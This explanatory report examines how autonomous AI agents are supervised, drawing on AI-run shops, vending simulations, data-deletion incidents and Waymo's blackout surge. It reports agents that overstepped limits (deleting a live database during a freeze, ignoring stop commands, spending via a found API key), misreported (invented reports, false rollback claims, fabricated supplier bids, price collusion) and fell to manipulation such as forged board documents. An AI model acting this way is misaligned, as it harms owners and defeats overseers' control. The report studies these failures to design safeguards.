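After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, probably replacing some of the discounts and giveaways. Anthropic writes that the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

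Cash wasn't a careful manager in other ways. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic stopped this with firmer prompts.

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A checker helps only if it catches errors the worker missed. If a worker gets 10% of decisions wrong and a checker independently overlooks a tenth of those errors, 1% of decisions end up wrong. If the checker overlooks the same things as the worker, the figure stays close to 10%.

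An engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Neither agent flagged a problem, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. Few people designing a snack shop would anticipate this, and a second agent running on the same model did not catch it.

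The required procedures probably worked better than Cash's supervision because they brought in outside information. A supplier's website can show that Claudius has the price wrong, while Cash seems to have relied largely on what Claudius reported. The experiment is weak evidence against AI supervisors in general, since it tested only one, which had a vague job and used the same model as the worker. Cursor's classifier, by contrast, is a separate model that answers one narrow question about each action.

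### What people still had to catch

Andon Labs was running similar machines in other offices, and its *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven of them, with six different AI models, more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in.

Staff could still read almost every conversation with customers, but they couldn't also read the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another. Andon Labs therefore had other AI models read short, overlapping excerpts of the record and report obvious misconduct. These models often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth, because the relevant facts were outside the excerpt. A reasoning model periodically read much longer excerpts to catch problems that developed slowly.

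Asking the agent directly was not a reliable check either, because it could invent records. An Andon Labs employee asked an agent built on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for its latest monthly safety inspection report. No such report existed, but the agent supplied a summary with dates and findings, linked to an invented file and claimed it had emailed a copy.

Human approval of purchases did work as a safeguard. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to confirm it first. Andon Labs plans to keep people in charge of such high-stakes steps until its models and controls can withstand tricks like this.

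Approving purchases doesn't stop an agent from making promises, though. One agent announced a Happy Hour during which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer arranged to buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had taken $40 in revenue on goods that would cost about $493,000. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Supervisors want agents to escalate problems like this, but the agent did so only after a human had raised the problem.

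### A shop and a café in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), which protects their wages from the agent's business mistakes.

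In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy covering this but had forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local news report that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

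A café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, has had similar trouble. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes its first weeks. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating, but it did worse at the daily work. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. By mid-May, the café had taken in $5,700 and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup.

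Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the surplus to memory. Once an old order drops out of the model's input, Mona can no longer take it into account. That could explain the napkins, but it fits some of the errors less well. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the 120 eggs that Mona ordered for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. This happened in the first week of inventory, and the cause seems to have been a poor understanding of the kitchen rather than a forgotten order.

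The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue. The losses are weaker evidence against Mona than the unneeded supplies, because a café with so few customers would struggle under any manager and there is no similar café with a human in charge to compare it with.

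### Vending-Bench: the same job in simulation

Researchers can run a simulated shop through the same months many times, while each real shop is a single trial. Andon Labs had built such a simulation before Project Vend. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find wholesalers, order by email, set prices and direct a second agent that filled the machine and collected the cash. The main agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it could keep unlimited notes.

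A run could last for 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours and covered months of simulated time. It ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, counting unsold goods at cost. Each model normally had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once. But its net worth grew in only three of its five runs. Those three must have averaged about $3,370, while the other two finished at or below the $500 they started with. In at least one run it sold nothing. A company that tried the model only once could have judged it either excellent or useless at running a shop.

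The bad runs usually began with the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to stock the machine and got an error, because the delivery came later in the day. Instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have, it started trying to solve a problem that did not exist.

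In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, and when its account was still charged the $2 fee, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action over goods that had in fact arrived. OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its actions in text instead of calling its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Few runs recovered from failures like these.

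Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents failed when their memory filled up and older messages began to drop out of the model's input. The table compares the average day each model made its last sale with the average day its memory was full.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Last sale (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
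| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The correlation between the last two columns is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits don't explain the breakdowns. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation rises to 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that its row comes from a single run. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that a full memory causes failure, because a model that writes more messages per simulated day both fills its memory and reaches the end of its run sooner.

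The way the runs failed is better evidence. Haiku stopped selling on average 24 days before its memory was full, and an agent can misread a delivery date without forgetting anything. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. A full memory evidently doesn't stop an agent at once, but it can still make the agent forget something it needs weeks later, as Petersson suspects happened in the café.

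### What newer models do better

Later models run simulated shops far more steadily than those in the 2025 test, where every model had runs that broke down. Shi, Li and colleagues tested five later models in *AutoVend* (2026), which puts an agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with demand based on a real company's sales. All 15 runs, three per model, ended with more money than they started with.

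Although the agents were steady, four of the five models did worse than a simple program that restocked by fixed rules. Only OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat it, by nearly half. Results still varied between runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of 46% of the mean for Kimi K3 and around 11% for three others. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly late in the run than early on. Shi and colleagues caution that conditions in the simulation also changed as the run went on, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents got worse.

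Some agents still failed to retain a correction. On day 163, one built on GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when the warehouse had only three units left. It got an error and fixed the order. On day 168 it made the same mistake and fixed it the same way. Claudius had similarly gone back to its discount codes, although the GLM agent's mistakes were harmless.

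Andon Labs has made its own simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, and the best models earn only a small part of that. In a separate version where agents compete with one another, Claude Opus 5 set a record in August 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182.

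Opus 5 achieved its result partly by inventing supplier bids, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports. Its rival GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Claude model, Fable 5, told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

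Anyone who opened the log would have noticed the report to the FBI, but a polite email that mentions a cheaper offer looks like ordinary business, so a supervisor now has to check whether the offer exists. It is unclear how often models would invent offers in a real shop. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), an Andon Labs co-founder argued that models behave differently in simulations, citing a case in which Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

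### Customers who adapt

Better models and tools have fixed many of the early failures. An agent that can see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss, and the newer reports contain nothing like Claude's claim that it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer. Pressure from customers is a different kind of problem because customers also learn. AutoVend simulates customers with an equation that responds to price, stock and weather, so they can't learn, for example, that the shopkeeper gives in on the third request.

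As Claudius became less willing to give discounts, Anthropic's staff tried other tricks. They tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and they interfered in a vote on a name for the chief executive agent. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that staff had elected Mihir as the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to step in. This is a shift in the sense used earlier, since people had studied the agent and changed its circumstances as a result.

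Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop. The agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. One of them used forged board documents to suspend the chief executive agent's authority, so the AI manager had become another target. A 2026 model would probably recognize some of these tricks, but reporters would also invent new ones.

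Customers can also make an agent look better than it is. Anthropic notes that its staff gradually got tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which helped the shop's results. A supervisor who saw only the sales figures could not have told whether Claudius had learned to refuse discounts or staff had stopped asking for them.

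## Agents that deleted live data: forgotten instructions and irreversible actions

The shop agents mostly lost money a little at a time, but an agent with access to a database or an inbox can do far more damage with one command. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a company's live database, and in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted much of a researcher's inbox. Both owners had told the agent not to act without permission, and both published accounts of what happened.

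### The Replit database

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, began posting about his experience with Replit on July 11, 2025. He hoped to have a working app within 30 days, according to Gizmodo's *Replit’s AI agent wipes company’s codebase during vibecoding session*.

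Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day, Lemkin was complaining of unrequested changes, overwritten code and made-up data. He declared a freeze, directing that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". *Replit’s new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, from his company SaaStr, reports that the agent kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

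During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that returned no results. It then executed commands that deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin discovered this on the ninth day, when the deletion was already complete and he could no longer stop it. When he asked the agent about it, its reply confirmed the deletion.

The agent also said it had "panicked instead of thinking", which is weak evidence about the cause. A model asked for its reasons will supply plausible ones, and this agent got other things wrong in the same conversation. It said it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been using it for nine days. More seriously, it told him that rolling the database back to an earlier version would not work. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

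SaaStr describes the agent's claim about the rollback as deception, but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may not have known the claim was false. Either way, an owner who believed the claim would have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge such a claim.

The deletion was possible because the app had a single database for both testing and live use. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. Commands that would have been harmless on a test copy therefore reached the real records.

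Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier restoration, and agent access to the documentation. He also promised a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a real freeze. Separating the databases is a stronger fix. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database, while the published app uses another. To look at live data, the agent reads a copy that it cannot change, according to Replit's *Development and production*.

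### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had tried OpenClaw on a small practice inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. She then gave it her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

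At 6:00 p.m., when the agent was already running commands, Yue asked what was going on. One command was labeled "Nuclear option" and was meant to trash every email older than February 15 that wasn't on the agent's list to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, with a comment in its code about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes.

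Unlike Lemkin, Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, but her attempt to interrupt the agent failed. A chat message is more text for the model to consider, and it may not reach the model until the current step is over. To stop an agent reliably, the software around the model has to recognize the stop command and end the run itself.

OpenClaw seems to have changed this almost at once. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases match two of her messages, and the version number corresponds to the day after her posts. The software still requires the phrase to stand alone, so "Stop don't do anything" might not work.

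Goldman reported that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes an exchange in which the agent wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The press accounts don't mention whether Yue got them back, but she probably could have. Archived emails stay in the account, and Gmail, which the agent was using, normally keeps trashed ones for 30 days.

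Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed her instruction. If so, the weeks of practice could not have revealed the problem, because the small inbox didn't fill the model's input. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said the earlier success had made her overconfident.

The explanation is likely but not certain. Yue had also deleted all the instructions she could find telling the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence that the rule was never lost, because her question had just restated it, and a model will readily answer that it remembers something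 it has just read. Determining whether the rule was lost would require a record of the text the model received before each command.

The agent then wrote a new rule into its memory requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. The rule would help if the software reloads the memory after each compaction, but it is still a written instruction, like the one that failed.

### Why instructions weaken during a run

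A rule that the user states once in conversation can lose its influence on an agent in two ways. It may stay in the model's input but compete with a growing amount of later text, or it may disappear when the software shortens the record. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, describes the second as one route to goal drift, an unintended shift in an agent's objective. There is little research on the subject. Only 103 of the papers deal with the theory, limits and safety of long runs, even after an extra search for them.

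Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, studied the first way. Near the start of a scripted debugging session, twelve models read a file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Gamage also added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 tools that the models didn't need.

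Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Prohibitions failed more often than requirements in three of the four models with detailed data, while the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules. Nothing had been removed from the models' input, and even the longest sessions fit easily in their context windows.

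Gamage attributes the decline to attention being spread over more text. Another possible reason is that the model can copy a required phrase from its earlier responses, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. Whatever the cause, a supervisor should not take a required phrase in every message as a sign that the agent is also obeying its prohibitions. Formatting rules are a limited proxy for rules against deleting data, and Gamage notes that compliance with rules about real operations may decline at a different rate.

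The survey also cites an experiment on the second way, *Governance Decay* (2026), by a different Chen. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a series of harmless tasks, and then a request that would break the rule if carried out. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule. Each model faced nine such scenarios three times under each condition.

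No model broke a rule when the full history was in context. After a single compaction, models broke rules in 30% of trials. When given no rule, they took the otherwise prohibited action in 47% of trials, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. Violation rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen then had another model judge whether the summary still contained the rule in 405 trials with five of the models. Some of these trials included text designed to crowd the rule out or get it dropped. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 trials where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 trials where it was missing. Chen tested this more directly with GLM-5.1 as the agent. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

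The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. Three different agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of trials when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude wrote them. A company that chooses a careful model as its agent should also check which model writes the summaries.

The effect of compaction also depended heavily on the type of rule. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. The increase was 14 points for deleting a live database. Yue's instruction to wait before tidying an inbox is closer to a spending limit, since archiving old email is normally helpful.

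These were simulations, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. The violation rate was 7% with a 300-word limit and 28% with a 15-word limit. An agent with room for longer summaries would probably forget less at each compaction, but a long run includes many compactions. In a separate test, the violation rate rose to 78% after four rounds of compaction.

Chen kept the rule out of the summary and had the software reinsert it word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. With the rule restored this way, three of the models also attempted a set of permitted actions and completed 99% of them. Anyone who builds agents should probably do this, but it only ensures that the agent sees the rule, not that it follows it. Lemkin's agent broke his freeze even though he had repeated it many times, and it could recite the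 freeze afterwards.

Withholding a permission in software works even if the agent ignores a rule it can see or no one has stated a rule. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports from July that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the user's actual home folder by mistake. The deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review.

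### When each remedy would have worked

The remedies differ in how early they act. The table shows what each would probably have done in the two incidents.

| Remedy | When it acts | Replit database | OpenClaw inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the rule after compaction | While the agent chooses an action | Doubtful, since repeated warnings had failed | Would probably have prevented the deletion if compaction was the cause |
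| Separate test and live systems | Before the agent can reach live data | Would have protected the live records | No help, because the task needed the real inbox |
| Read-only access | When the command reaches the data | Would have blocked the deletion | Would have blocked the first deletion |
| Approval enforced by software | Before the command runs | Would have worked if Lemkin had understood the command | Would have held back the first deletion |
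| A working stop command | During the run | Too late | Could have limited the loss from about 6:01 p.m. |
| Delayed deletion | Between the command and the erasure | Would have left time to restore the records | The trash folder probably did this |
| Backup | After the loss | Lemkin recovered the data | Could have restored the emails |
| Spending limit | When costs reach the limit | No help | No help |

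Read-only access would have suited Yue's task especially well, because she wanted suggestions, and an agent can make those without being able to delete anything. She could then have deleted the emails herself, or given the agent permission to delete only those on a list she had checked. But an agent with read-only access can't finish the job alone, which may be why people grant full access from the start.

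Approval is a useful safeguard only if the person understands what the command will do. If Lemkin's agent had asked to clear the test database, he might well have agreed, because he didn't know that it was also the live one. A request to delete a temporary folder would have looked just as harmless, even if the agent had mistaken the home folder for the temporary one. Separating test and live systems protects the live data even when the agent and the person make the same mistake.

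Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (lifeof_jer), a company founder describes how Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and all the backups of its storage volume. The deletion took one call to the hosting provider and nine seconds, too little time for anyone to interrupt it. The remedy is to keep a copy under a separate account that the agent can't use. Owners also need to know how to restore the data without the agent's help, since Lemkin's agent was wrong about restoration.

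Delayed deletion has a similar weakness, since a trash folder doesn't protect emails from an agent that can empty it. However, the delay causes little inconvenience, and a person has to make a decision only if something goes wrong. Software can delay the deletion of database records by marking them as deleted, hiding them from the app and erasing them a week later.

A message can't be taken back once someone has read it. The Daily Star reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and it then sent more than 500 unsolicited messages. A short delay before sending would help. An hourly limit on messages would also help, and would have stopped most of the 500 even if no one was watching.

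Spending limits work the same way for money. They would not have helped Lemkin or Yue, since a delete command costs almost nothing, but they matter for agents that run overnight. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, a user describes a run that spent about $700 while they slept. Each improvement to a scanning program changed the scope of the job and set off another full round of checks. The user had authorized the task, but not nearly that much work.

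A limit has to cover every way the agent can spend. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* describes a job that a user had divided among ten Codex sessions. When one session used up its subscription allowance, it wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid service directly, using a key it had found in the working folder. The calls cost about $453 in a single day. The bill for July came to $812.47, so the $600 limit the user had set for the organization evidently did not stop the charges. Removing the key from the folder would have prevented both the direct calls and the overspending.

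### How many actions need this protection

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible, or 8 in every 1,000. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of those eight could review them in four minutes. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 1,000 actions would have a 99.97% chance of including at least one.

Review takes much longer for an agent that handles email. At the same rate, Yue would need two and a half hours to approve 300 emails one by one. Approving a list makes more sense for a job like hers, and that is roughly what she had asked for.

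The incidents also show that whether a deletion can be undone depends as much on the system it runs on as on the command. Lemkin got his data back and Yue probably could have, so neither deletion clearly belongs in the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic estimates are irreversible. Without a backup or trash folder, the same commands would have been irreversible. A single tool call may not show whether a backup exists, so Anthropic's estimate could be too high or too low.

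Most irreversible actions are what the user wanted. News reports of deleted databases are little help in estimating how often agents take a wrong one, because nobody reports the runs that went well. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have about 80 irreversible actions a day. If one in a hundred of those were a mistake, there would be 0.8 mistakes a day, or four in a working week. Reviewing all 80 would take 40 minutes a day, which is worthwhile if one of the four mistakes could be a lost database.

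This assumes that the software can identify which actions need human review. Suppose 8 of every 1,000 actions are irreversible, and the software uses a classifier that recognizes 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Over 1,000 actions, the person would get about 27 requests, about 7 of them for irreversible actions, and on average 0.8 irreversible actions would go through without review. At 10,000 actions a day, an average of 8 irreversible actions would go through unreviewed daily. Companies can reduce that number without a better classifier by removing permissions the agent doesn't need and by adding backups and delays, because the classifier doesn't have to recognize actions that the agent can't take or that someone can undo.

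## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout: when every vehicle asks for help at once

One person can review 80 risky actions a day if the requests come at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco caused many driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to send requests for human help at about the same time. There were so many requests that the people answering them fell behind, and waiting cars blocked streets.

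### How Waymo's remote assistance works

A Waymo taxi drives itself, with no one in the driver's seat and no one steering it remotely. When the driving software can't make a decision with confidence, it sends a question to a human assistant in an operations centre. This is escalation, as when a coding agent pauses to ask its developer a question, but the car may be stopped in traffic while it waits for an answer.

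Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends a human assistant a request to identify which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant looks at live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. In harder cases, the assistant can suggest a path. The car controls its own steering and braking throughout and can reject the suggestion.

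Waymo gave more detail in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who published it with letters from the self-driving truck company Aurora (2026) and five other firms. The assistants wait in a common pool rather than watching particular cars. Each takes the next question they are certified to answer, then returns to the pool, usually within seconds. Most of the time, the car resolves its question before the answer arrives. A car that can't keep a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over.

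A shared pool needs far fewer people than assigning a watcher to each car, since most cars need no help at any given moment. But the pool works only if a car detects that it needs help and someone is free to answer.

### What happened on December 20

The outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco and at one point left 130,000 customers without power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), the fullest account of what the cars did, reports that 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

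Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

They also worked for the first few hours of this blackout. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited for answers. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or returning them to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

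The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had there. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's filing gives no durations.

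The city couldn't easily report the problem either. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The backup channel therefore failed for the same reason as the main one. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

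Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. Each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do, but that design included waiting for confirmation, which was safe only while answers came quickly.

### Why a small reserve of staff is not enough

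Waymo treats the frequency of requests as confidential, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2,000 cars each ask one question every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. That makes 1,000 questions an hour, which keeps about 17 operators busy on average. If the cars ask independently, more than 25 questions will be open at once only about 2% of the time. A company with 25 operators on duty would answer nearly every car promptly.

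Now suppose a blackout makes each car request help ten minutes after its last answer. At first the 2,000 cars send 200 requests a minute, which would take 200 operators to handle, but the 25 on duty can answer only 25. Within ten minutes, about 1,100 cars are stopped. The queue eventually levels off, with 250 cars driving and 1,750 stopped, only because waiting cars don't send new requests.

| Invented example with 25 operators | Ordinary day | Blackout |
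|---|---|---|
| Time between a car's questions | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Operators needed for prompt answers, on average | 17 | 200 |
| Cars stopped at any moment | about 17 | about 1,750 |
| Average stop per question | about 1 minute | about 70 minutes |

The 25 operators could keep up until the number of questions rose by half. Just below that point, most cars would still get an answer soon, but just above it, the queue would grow for as long as the extra demand lasted. This may be why the afternoon of December 20 looked normal until about five. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told the city hearing that the cars handled the early stages of the outage. He said the outage's scale and the cars' caution at fully dark signals caused trouble as it continued into the evening.

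This kind of staffing relies on edge cases being independent. A fallen tree stops one car and an oddly parked truck stops another, so across thousands of cars the number of requests for help is fairly steady. A larger fleet therefore seems to need proportionally fewer staff in reserve. But an event such as a citywide blackout affects all the cars in the area at once, so peak demand grows with the fleet, and data from years of ordinary days don't show how high it could be.

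One request for help can also lead to others, because a car waiting at an intersection blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may then need help too. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, describes lines of Waymos in which the first car doesn't know what to do and "the rest turn into paperweights".

The average load doesn't look overwhelming in Waymo's figures. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened between noon and 5:55 p.m., and each had needed a one-minute answer, they would have kept about 20 assistants busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty at a time two months later. The backlog must therefore have come from something other than the average load, possibly a sharp peak around 5 p.m., too few assistants certified for this type of question, or many additional questions from cars stuck in the congestion.

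The type of question probably mattered as well. Cars usually resolve their own questions, which removes most of the load on the pool of assistants. But according to the filing, cars that ask for confirmation at dark signals wait until an assistant has dealt with the request, so the pool lacked this relief when the company most needed it.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of questions they send. This is better than hiring more people to answer them, because one person's decision can replace thousands of answers to the same question. But a mistake in that decision would affect every car in the region, so it deserves more care than an answer to a single car.

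The company also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. On December 20, service was not suspended until almost an hour after the surge. In the invented example, most of the cars would have stopped well before then. Waymo told the city hearing in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added.

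Another robotaxi company, Zoox, manages the demand for help from its assistants as well as the supply. In its letter, which is in the same collection as Aurora's, Zoox says that it monitors in real time how busy its assistants are. If necessary, it adds staff, moves the work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road early costs the company fares, but it works for any kind of surge.

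A fix for blackouts does not prepare the cars for other disruptions. On July 4, 2026, dozens stalled in the crowds and traffic around San Francisco's fireworks show. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area, and others stopped in travel lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Lurie then asked the state to require companies to prove before deployment that they are ready for large events.

### Stopping as a fallback

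When a car can't tell whether it is safe to go, stopping is usually the safest choice for that car. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and does little harm, which is nearly always the case for a coding agent. For a car, the harm depends on where it stops and how many others have stopped nearby, since a few dozen stationary taxis can close a street where one would only be a nuisance.

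People outside the company bear much of the burden. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, and other city leaders complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". On March 1, 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) presented the incident as a sign that remote supervision has limits when someone needs urgent intervention. An assistant who responds to requests from the car can't do much if the car hasn't sent one, or if the car needs to get out of the way immediately.

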